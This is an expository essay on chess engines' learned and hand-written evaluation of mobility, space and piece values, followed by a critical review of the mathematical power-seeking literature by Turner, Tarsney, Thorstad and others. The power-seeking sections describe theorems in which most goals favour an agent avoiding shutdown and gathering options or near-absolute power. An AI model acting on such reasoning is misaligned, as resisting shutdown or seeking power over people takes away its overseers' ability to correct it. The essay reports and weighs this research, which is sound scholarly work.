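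Pell came closest to sampling goals systematically. *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) described a program that invents new games by drawing features such as board size and types of movement from probability distributions. Pell later reported that the knowledge built into Metagamer, a game-playing program, was useful in games its programmer had not seen in advance. But that knowledge included more than mobility, so the result doesn't show how much mobility contributed. Playing the same games with the mobility terms switched off would show this, although the answer would still depend on the distributions Pell chose.

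## Engines that learned their own evaluation, 2017 to 2026

Stockfish kept a hand-written evaluation function until 2023. Its programmers had tuned the weights over years of test games, so the function records what people had come to think mobility, space and tempo were worth. Engines that learn their own evaluation can show whether the same values appear when nobody writes them in.

### Stockfish's hand-written terms

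A copy of the Stockfish source code from 2022 contains a late version of the function. Most features have one score for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the engine blends the two as pieces leave the board. On its internal scale, a pawn is worth about 125 units in the middlegame and 210 in the endgame.

The mobility term counts the squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks, not its legal moves. It leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack and some that the player's own pieces block. The engine then looks up a bonus for the resulting count. The table gives some of the middlegame bonuses.

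| Piece | No squares | Four squares | Most squares possible | Average gain per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | −62 | +3 | +37 (8 squares) | 12 |
| Bishop | −47 | +39 | +96 (13 squares) | 11 |
| Rook | −60 | +4 | +67 (14 squares) | 9 |
| Queen | −29 | +18 | +119 (27 squares) | 5 |

In Stockfish, a square is worth about a tenth of a pawn on average for knights and bishops, which is the value Shannon guessed for a legal move in 1950. Shannon gave every move the same weight, but in Stockfish the first few squares matter most. A bishop's first four squares add 86 units and the other nine add only 57. One would expect this pattern if squares stand for options. When options have random values, as in the model of ignorance, a second option adds 1/6 and a tenth adds less than 1/100.

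One term comes very close to option value. If a rook has three squares or fewer and its own king shuts it in, the player loses 55 units in the middlegame. The penalty doubles if the player has lost the right to castle. The rook is equally cramped in both cases, so the extra 55 units penalize the loss of a way to free it later. Another term rewards restricting the opponent by adding 6 or 7 units for each square that both sides attack and the opponent does not protect strongly.

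The engine measures space by counting safe squares in the middle four columns on the player's own side of the board. A safe square behind one of the player's own pawns counts twice if the opponent does not attack it. The engine multiplies the total by w²/16, where w is the number of the player's pieces and pawns, minus 3, plus an allowance for blocked pawns. At the start of a game each side has eight such squares and w is 13, which gives 84 units. With twelve pieces and pawns left, the same eight squares are worth 40. The engine drops the term once the players have exchanged material worth about two queens, so the programmers valued space only while a player had enough pieces to use it.

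Tempo was the simplest evaluation term. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, gave the player to move a fixed bonus. Stockfish's 2022 code has no such bonus.

### Neural networks replace the terms

Stockfish 12 also introduced a neural network small and fast enough to score leaves during the search. According to a copy of the project's wiki on Lichess, the network receives only basic inputs such as piece positions, and the hand-written function was about 250 Elo points weaker. Stockfish kept the hand-written function for three years, mainly for positions where one side was far ahead in material and speed mattered more than accuracy.

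Stockfish's programmers removed its hand-written evaluation function in mid-2023. The function had made up about a quarter of the engine's code. Removing it weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo points, measured in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to their note, reposted as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Stockfish announced that version 16.1 was the first official release to rely entirely on neural networks.

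Stockfish 18, the current version in 2026, has no hand-written mobility, space or tempo term, but its network receives extra inputs that describe which pieces are under threat. Stockfish trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions scored by Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

Stockfish is therefore an imperfect test of whether these values appear on their own. People chose the threat inputs, and the network learns to reproduce another engine's scores. The first networks also learned from engine searches, so they could have picked up a preference for mobility from a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero was not trained on another engine's scores or searches.

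### Learning from results alone

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, a single program that could learn chess, Go or shogi from the rules. Its neural network receives the positions of the pieces over the last eight plies and a few facts such as castling rights. It produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result. A search uses these outputs to explore promising lines, running 800 simulations before each move during training.

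The network starts with random settings, so at first it plays almost at random. The program then plays against itself and adjusts the network to better predict which moves the search favoured and whether the player went on to win, draw or lose. AlphaZero has no built-in rule that a queen is worth more than a pawn and, unlike Pell's general game player, no built-in measure of mobility.

### Looking for mobility inside the network

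McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human chess concepts could be read from the network. Their group included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. To test a layer for a concept such as mobility, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and used Stockfish 8 to calculate a mobility score for each.
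2. They fitted a formula, called a probe, that predicted this score from a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. A penalty kept the probe from using too many of them.
3. They applied the probe to 30,000 new positions and measured its accuracy by r². A probe that always guesses the average score gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer, at many points in training, and for more than a hundred other concepts. The probes had to be simple because the board position determines how mobile the pieces are. A powerful enough probe could calculate the mobility score itself and would seem to find it in any network. As a check, they ran the probes on the raw board input and on random targets.

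Probes could recover many concepts early in a training run of a million steps, often from around step 32,000. Stockfish 8's total score, which includes material, mobility and space, was hard to recover before step 16,000. By step 64,000, probes recovered it with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. A second training run gave similar results.

A probe could always recover how many pieces each player had, since the board input shows this directly, but it could recover the difference in material between the two sides only after the network had been trained. In well-trained networks, this difference was easiest to recover from an early layer and harder from later ones. McGrath and colleagues took this to mean that the network calculates the difference as an intermediate step and then either discards it or stores it in a more complicated form.

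They also tested which concepts went with the network's own judgement of a position. Using six of Stockfish's scores, they predicted AlphaZero's value v with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>6</sub>c<sub>6</sub> + b)

where each c is a score divided by its standard deviation, each w is a fitted weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material began to carry weight at about step 16,000. Mobility, king safety and threats followed from about step 32,000. Space appeared late and had a comparatively low weight.

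The mobility result is stronger than Slater's first chart of master games, where a lead in moves might only have reflected a lead in pieces. Here the formula also included material, and mobility still helped to predict the value. The low weight for space is harder to interpret. Mobility and control of space overlapped heavily in Slater's games, and when two measures overlap, a fitted formula can assign most of the weight to one of them. Stockfish's space score also tends to be zero late in a game, when few pieces remain.

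AlphaZero may have learned the value of mobility after that of material because mobility's benefits take longer to appear. Losing a queen usually decides a game quickly, while better-placed pieces may take many moves to bring an advantage. An untrained network gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search covers too many moves to look far ahead. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before long-term planning, and a test gave this slight support. The network from step 64,000 was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from step 32,000 in sharp openings and 343 points stronger in quiet ones.

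### Why readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows only a correlation, so Turing's objection about the laundry also applies to the inside of a network. Suppose a network tracked how many pieces had left their starting squares but never calculated mobility. Developed pieces usually have more moves, so a probe could still recover much of the mobility score. The formula for v has the same weakness, since AlphaZero's value and mobility might rise together because both depend on something else.

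McGrath and colleagues explained why it is difficult to remedy this by changing one concept and seeing whether the evaluation changes. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its king from check. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king, so two concepts change at once. Researchers could instead alter the numbers inside the network that seem to represent a concept, but this might put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless.

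Beal and Smith's random-number matches therefore remain better evidence that having more choices than the opponent helps cause wins. The AlphaZero results show that an engine rewarded only for game outcomes comes to score positions much as if someone had given it a mobility term.

Probes also find only the concepts that someone thought to test. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero without naming them first. The researchers kept those that another AI agent could learn and that differed from patterns in human games, then asked four leading grandmasters to study examples. AlphaZero therefore seems to share the traditional values and also to have concepts that chess teachers have no names for.

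### Piece values under altered rules

A learned evaluation can also show which values persist when the rules change. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants. For each set of rules, they used 10,000 self-play games, at one second per move, to fit the piece values that best predicted the result from the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece.

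The table shows seven of the ten sets of rules, with a pawn counting as 1. The last column gives the pawn's value on a scale where a knight is worth 3.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Pawn, if a knight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 0.98 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 1.01 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 1.02 |
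| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 1.02 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 0.97 |
| Torpedo: pawns may always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 1.33 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 1.67 |

In all ten games, the order of the pieces from most to least valuable was queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn. The values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, although no one had given AlphaZero any piece values. Differences in skill can't explain the results, because the same engine played both sides.

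Pawn values changed most, rising in all four variants that gave pawns extra moves. In Torpedo chess, part of the gain must come from faster promotion, since 28.7% of games included a pawn that promoted with a two-square move. But the variant that allowed pawns to move sideways raised their value even more, although a sideways move brings a pawn no closer to promotion. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's pawns were worth more because they had more moves available.

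The effect was not symmetrical, since removing the pawn's initial two-square move barely changed its value against the knight. Rooks also lost value in variants that did not alter how they move. The estimates come without margins of error, so the small differences may not mean much.

Most of these variants change what players can do but keep checkmate as the aim. The exception, counting stalemate as a win, changes the aim only slightly. The table therefore shows that the values hold across situations, but gives little evidence about whether they hold across goals.

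The same games measure the value of a tempo, since the only lasting difference between the sides is that White moves first. In ordinary chess, White scored 54.1% at the end of training, 51.8% at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. White scored above 50% in every variant at all three speeds, although some leads at one minute were too small to distinguish from chance in 1,000 games. These results agree with the assumption behind the null move, but the advantage shrinks as the players search more.

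### Legal moves and playable moves

Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how many moves are worth considering, based on how widely AlphaZero's network spreads its probabilities across moves before the search begins. If it gives three moves a third each, there are three candidates, however many other moves are legal. Over the first 20 plies of ordinary chess, their figures work out to roughly four candidates per ply, compared with about 26 legal moves.

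The number of legal moves and the number of playable openings can change in opposite directions. Torpedo chess gives pawns more legal moves, but AlphaZero's network treated only about half as many 20-ply openings as playable as it did in ordinary chess. Limiting pawns to one square removes legal moves but multiplied the number of playable openings by about 30,000. Players have more good enough moves when pawns are slow, because many quiet moves go unpunished.

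Counting candidate moves comes closer to measuring option value than counting legal moves, but a player still needs more of them than the opponent has. The one-square variant was among the most drawish, while Torpedo was among the most decisive. In the two ordinary chess openings that Tomašev and colleagues compared, White had more candidate moves than Black, and this lead faded along with White's first-move advantage.

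### Giving up material

If AlphaZero valued material for its own sake, it should hold on to its pieces. To see how its play changed during training, Kramnik studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network for McGrath and colleagues, without having seen their measurements. The version from step 16,000 lost games because it misjudged material in complex positions. The version from step 32,000 judged piece values well but underestimated the long-term sacrifices that the version from step 64,000 made to attack the king. The version from step 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material.

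AlphaZero therefore learned what its pieces were usually worth before it learned when to sacrifice them. An engine that treats material as a means to winning should learn in this order, because it needs an estimate of a piece's usual value to judge when something else is worth more.

The variant that lets players capture their own pieces gives an even clearer example. A player who captures their own pawn loses the pawn and uses a turn, and gains only a better square for the capturing piece or an open line. Tomašev and colleagues found such captures in 52.5% of games, but in only 0.7% of moves. Pawns were 86.9% of the pieces given up, and bishops and knights about a tenth. Players used these captures to open lines for an attack or to free a king from a mating net. AlphaZero thus gave up material for mobility when that helped it win, and the small share of moves suggests that it seldom helped.

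### When more advantage is worth nothing

AlphaZero also sometimes captured its own queen. Tomašev and colleagues described most of these captures as unnecessary moves in positions it was already winning. When stalemate counted as a win, AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated.

This carelessness came from how AlphaZero was trained. Programmers often make an early reward worth more than a late one by applying a discount, such as 1% for each move. A win on the next move would be worth 0.99, and a win in 30 moves 0.74. AlphaZero had no discount, so both were worth 1. Once every sensible move led to a certain win, it got no extra reward for winning faster or keeping its queen.

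The same limit is clearer in Go because the game ends with a score. Suppose White is well ahead but has one group of stones that Black might still capture. White can use the next move to make the group safe or to surround more territory. In the table, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each point of White's average lead adds 0.01.

| White's move | Chance of winning | Average lead | Value of the result alone | Value with points added |
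|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the group safe | 99% | 4 points | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Take more territory | 97% | 12 points | 0.94 | 1.06 |

An engine that values only the result makes the group safe, giving up eight points for an extra 2% chance of winning. This can look like a mistake to a human observer. An engine that also values points takes the territory instead if it gives each point a weight above 0.005.

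KataGo, an open-source Go program, searches mainly for a win but also gives some weight to the expected score, so it has a reason to keep playing for points after the result is no longer in doubt. An engine that aims only at winning can learn the use of territory equally well, but it tends to collect less of it once the win is secure.

An engine rewarded only for winning will keep trying to extend a comfortable lead until further points no longer make the win more certain. If another ten points would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70%, the reward favors taking them. In an even game, extra points may keep raising that chance until close to the end.

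## The power-seeking theorems and their critics, 2005 to 2026

AlphaZero and Stockfish show what is useful across many positions when the goal is fixed. Researchers who study power-seeking mathematically instead fix an environment, vary the goal, and ask which actions serve the most goals.

### Measuring influence without a goal

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that scores a state by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, without reference to any goal. Formally, empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its observation n steps later. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

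In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. With a base-2 logarithm, an agent that can reach eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, and an agent in a dead end has 0. An agent with ten actions that all lead to the same observation also has 0, because it can reach only one distinguishable outcome.

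Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, objected that the score depends on an arbitrary choice of n, the number of steps. Suppose a hub has two side rooms that lead only back to it. An agent that starts at the hub can be in either side room after one step, so the score is 1 bit. After two steps it is always back at the hub, so the score is 0. The score keeps alternating between these values as n grows.

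Empowerment can also fail to measure an agent's control over its route. Suppose an agent passes through either a left or a right gate and then settles in either a left or a right field. In one environment each gate leads only to the field on its own side, and in another both gates lead to both fields. The agent can reach two places at each step in either environment, so the empowerment scores are equal. But an agent that wants the left gate and the right field can get both only in the second environment.

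The informal argument for power-seeking developed separately. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems would have reason to gain power because it would help them achieve their goals. Bostrom's thesis followed four years later.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt at a proof in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises and criticises it. Their agent divides resources among the regions of a universe to maximise the regions' total value. If the agent doesn't care about a region and can gain value elsewhere by stripping it, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. If the agent cares about the region by at most c, the same holds when stripping the region would gain it more than c elsewhere.

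Thorstad replied that the conclusion depends on the values assigned to the regions. If a designer gave a high value to the region where people live, resources would flow into it. The proof shows that an agent can do harm through indifference, but not how likely indifference is.

### From states and rewards to POWER

Turner and colleagues assumed less about the agent's goals. They worked with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state.

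A reward function sets the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γ<sup>t</sup> times its full amount. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues wrote this maximum as V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) for an agent that starts in state s with reward function R.

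They defined the POWER of a state by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E<sub>R</sub>[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

E<sub>R</sub> is the average over the chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the weighted total into an average reward per step.

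Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. If it goes left, it enters a closet it can never leave. If it goes right, it enters a hall, where it can stay or walk on into a garden it can never leave. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the closet, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the closet has a POWER of 1/2. From the hall, the agent can settle in either the hall or the garden, and it chooses the better one. The better of two draws averages 2/3, as it did in the search with random leaf scores, so the hall has a POWER of 2/3. Turner and colleagues obtained 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a state with two lasting choices.

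A choice adds less to POWER if the agent can't stick with it. Suppose the hall instead had an alcove that the agent could enter but had to leave on the next step. Even if the alcove had the better reward, the agent could collect it only every other step. The hall's POWER would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

A step that the agent can undo changes POWER very little if the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states lead to each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large changes in POWER must therefore come from moves that are impossible or slow to reverse.

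POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If only the closet ever has a reward, it has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states that did not rely on one favourable distribution.

### The permutation argument

They solved this by redistributing the rewards in a given reward function among the states in every possible way. The table shows these arrangements for rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in the corridor example, with the corridor's own reward fixed because it doesn't affect the choice. The last two columns show the best average reward per step after each choice when γ is 0.9.

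| Closet | Hall | Garden | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

Going left is best in the first two rows and going right in the other four. Swapping the rewards of the closet and the hall turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth.

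The same swap works for any reward function that favours going left. After the swap, going right is better, because the agent can get in the hall what it would have got in the closet, and can get in the closet only what the hall used to offer. Two different reward functions never turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

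Turner and colleagues used "most reward functions" to mean that, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards strictly favour the larger set of options as strictly favour the smaller one. They used the same definition for probability distributions over reward functions.

"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it includes an even split. If γ is 0.4, the garden's reward of 10 in the fifth row is worth only 4 to an agent in the corridor, so going left becomes better and the rows divide three to three. When the larger set includes an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, Turner and colleagues also ruled out the reverse claim, that most reward functions favour the smaller set.

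Their proposition on keeping options open requires a strict symmetry. By swapping pairs of states, one must be able to turn every course of events open after the first action into one open after the second, step for step. There are two further conditions:

- For the claim about which action is optimal, the agent must have no way into either region except through these two actions.
- For the claim about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to its starting state after taking the action with fewer options.

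A delay of one step can break the symmetry. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an agent that can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Turner drew the reward of each state, including the waiting state, at random. An agent that hardly values the future compares only the immediate rewards of candy and waiting, and each is best for half of the reward functions. For a very patient agent, waiting is best for two-thirds of them, because it leads to two of the three final states.

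Turner and colleagues proved a second theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It compares the sets of states, or cycles of states, where an agent can remain forever, regardless of how long the agent takes to get there. An agent with a randomly rearranged reward function is more likely to end up in the larger set if that set contains a copy of the smaller one and the remaining lasting outcomes involve none of the same states.

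Researchers often represent shutdown in an MDP as a single state that the agent can't leave. The theorem implies that if the agent could instead settle in many other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ways unrelated to its usual score, favour staying alive for now.

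Turner's post applied the same idea to noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent. Each final board was equally likely to be the one the agent wanted, whether or not it was a win. In one position, a single move kept five final boards reachable, while every other move ended the game at once. If the agent was patient, that single move was best for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%.

Even a patient agent doesn't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues gave an example where one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first state gives access to every lasting outcome that the second does, and to one more. Yet the second path is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the extra outcome has the highest reward.

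### Agents that do not choose optimally

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that this can give odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

They therefore defined a version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows. Suppose going left leads to a choice between two final states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows every action has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If it can't find the two rare actions, its POWER on the right is only 1/2, so going left gives it more POWER.

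In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimal choice. They considered any procedure with adjustable settings, such as the utilities an agent assigns to outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

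For example, suppose Pac-Man can end the game by meeting a ghost, eating an apple or eating a cherry, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. He must survive to eat the apple or the cherry. The table shows how many of the six possible orders make survival more likely than death under four ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
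|---|---|---|---|
| Take the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even an agent that always chooses the worst outcome usually survives, because two of the three outcomes require survival. An agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

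Turner and Tadepalli also proved that a larger set of options can produce a stronger tendency. If n suitable rearrangements each turn a setting that favours the smaller set into a different one that favours the larger, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Here n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's utility with the apple's or the cherry's.

Their main example of learning was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early method for training agents to play such games, explores too little to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for treasure, so changing those rewards can't retarget it to another room. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If it stays in the first room because the key has the higher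 reward, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword.

The prediction also depends on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to later outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless the agent's first action is to climb down a ladder, and four other actions are available. If the settings assign rewards to actions, any of those four can draw the agent away from the ladder, so the player will usually die. If they assign rewards to later outcomes, most of those outcomes require the player to survive, so the agent will usually climb down.

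### From reward functions to trained agents

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his blog post. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

The post treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, rewards change a network's internal settings during training, and the trained network does not necessarily seek reward in new situations. Knowing which policies are optimal for most reward functions may therefore do little to help predict what trained agents do.

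In his note, Turner pointed to the 2022 paper as a more realistic treatment. That paper treats the reward function as a setting of the training process and examines whether changing it changes what the trained agent does. This partly answers the objection, but experiments would have to show whether swapping rewards reliably redirects an agent. Turner and Tadepalli argued that better training methods would be easier to retarget, but described their extension of this argument to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

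*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, is also about trained agents. Thorstad grouped it with the two papers by Turner and his co-authors, as work that supports the claim that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown but does not establish that they will pursue power over people.

More broadly, Thorstad objected that the models use simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to represent the thinking of an agent clever enough to overpower humanity. An agent that clever might weigh reasons for and against shutdown that a single number attached to a state can't capture. Turner and Tadepalli's result depends less on a particular model of thought because it covers many ways of choosing, but someone still has to show that a sophisticated agent meets the result's conditions.

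### Do the counts predict anything?

Thorstad also objected to treating rearranged reward functions as a guide to what designers will build. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling them at random. Designers don't choose reward functions that way either.

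Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answered that designers may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the permutation argument gives no evidence about how hard reward design is.

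Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how a model divides the world into states. He imagined replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside it, the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

The corridor example has the same weakness. Suppose the closet has three corners, each a separate state where the agent can settle. A very patient agent now has three places to settle on the left and two on the right. With independent uniform rewards, going left is best for three-fifths of reward functions, although the closet is no bigger and still has no exit.

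Thorstad offered defenders of the theorems a choice. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowing how the agent values states, which the counting argument was meant to avoid. They can instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have a simple way to make agents harmless. The first answer seems better, and it means the theorems predict behaviour only when the states in the model match differences that matter to the agent.

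### Useful to have and likely to be pursued

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad used this distinction to question Bostrom's inference from the first to the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

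This objection is weaker against the theorems than against the informal argument, because optimality in the theorems already takes every reward into account. If a reward function heavily penalises robbery, robbing the bank isn't optimal. The objection is stronger against predictions of catastrophe based on the theorems. Thorstad pointed out that an agent might keep its options open without valuing them enough to disempower humanity.

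According to Thorstad, Gallow found that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we should expect the agent to favour only preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also doubted that disempowering people would preserve an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes another criticism by Gallow. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful by definition, and the claim that agents would benefit from it is uninteresting.

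Tarsney replied by defining power without referring to the agent's own ends. He represented each option by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to every final outcome. One option gives more power than another if its set includes all the other's lotteries and at least one more. An agent is more likely to choose the option with more power if, as he assumed, every arrangement of its utilities is equally likely.

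Tarsney accepted that the proof was elementary but argued that the result still implies something a definition alone would not establish, namely that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. The result also covers survival and free information, because neither removes any lottery that was available before. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and an agent that receives information can ignore it.

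### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's. Tarsney tried to compare more options by allowing outcomes to trade places, as Turner and colleagues had done with states. An option then gives at least as much power as another if its set includes a relabelled copy of the other's set. An agent with random utilities is at least as likely to choose that option, but not always more likely. If the copy also lies inside the larger set without touching its boundary, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it.

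Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of options can always predict what such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each option.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
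|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average over independent uniform utilities | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please and wants to avoid the one bad outcome prefers different options from an agent that is hard to please and wants a better chance of the one good outcome. This is true even if we know nothing about which outcome is the exception.

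POWER assigns every state a number, and with uniform utilities these two options would tie. But the tie comes from the chosen distribution, and either agent in the first two rows would clearly prefer one option. Predicting which option an agent will choose requires knowing something about its utilities.

Under Tarsney's result, power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That much control helps with almost any goal, so an agent may accept large risks to get it. If many agents of similar strength limit one another, their options will more often be impossible to rank, and the general argument for power-seeking will predict less.

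Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagined friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. But if they want different pizzas and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it. Like Turner and colleagues before him, Tarsney left open when agents in general would have reason to disempower one another.

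## How far the engine results match the theorems

In 2021 a reader commenting on the power-seeking theorems connected them with Beal and Smith's chess experiment. A search over random scores has no information about how to win, yet it tends to choose moves that give its own side more freedom. The commenter concluded that mobility matters in every game like chess, because it is "useful to have more legal moves no matter what your goal is". If the comparison is sound, Beal and Smith's experiment was a small example of what the theorems later proved.

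### Where the mathematics is the same

Suppose an engine with no opponent has to choose between two doors, one leading to two possible endings and the other to five. If it gives each ending a random score and searches for the highest, it takes the second door 5/7 of the time, because each of the seven endings is equally likely to have the highest score.

The numbers could instead record how much an agent wants each ending. For a patient agent with random wants of this kind, the second door is best with probability 5/7. The calculation is the same whether the numbers stand for a programmer's ignorance or an agent's goal. In both cases, the best of five draws averages 5/6 and the best of two averages 2/3.

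The definitions are also close. Levene and Fenner defined a move's probability as the share of all possible score assignments for which minimax chooses it. Turner and colleagues also counted reward assignments, but their definition of "most" is stricter, because the preference has to hold within each group of assignments that rearrange the same numbers.

One of Levene and Fenner's examples passes this stricter test. After move a, Black has two replies, and White has three moves after each. After move b, Black has three replies, and White has two moves after each. This gives 12 leaves in total, and there are 4,096 ways to assign each a score of 1 or 2. Move a is strictly better in 1,813 of these assignments, b is strictly better in 405, and the rest are ties. The table groups some of the assignments by how many leaves score 2.

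| Leaves that score 2 | a strictly better | b strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 8 | 140 |
| 6 | 505 | 125 | 294 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 63 |

Move a leads for every number from 2 to 10, and the moves tie outside that range. This is only one small tree with two possible scores, but it shows that a preference of the kind in the theorems can persist when Black makes some of the choices.

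### Whose replies count

The commenter explained the preference for mobility by saying that the most extreme score is equally likely to be at any leaf, so the search tends to pick the branch with the most leaves. On this view, even a two-ply search should mildly favour moves that allow more replies.

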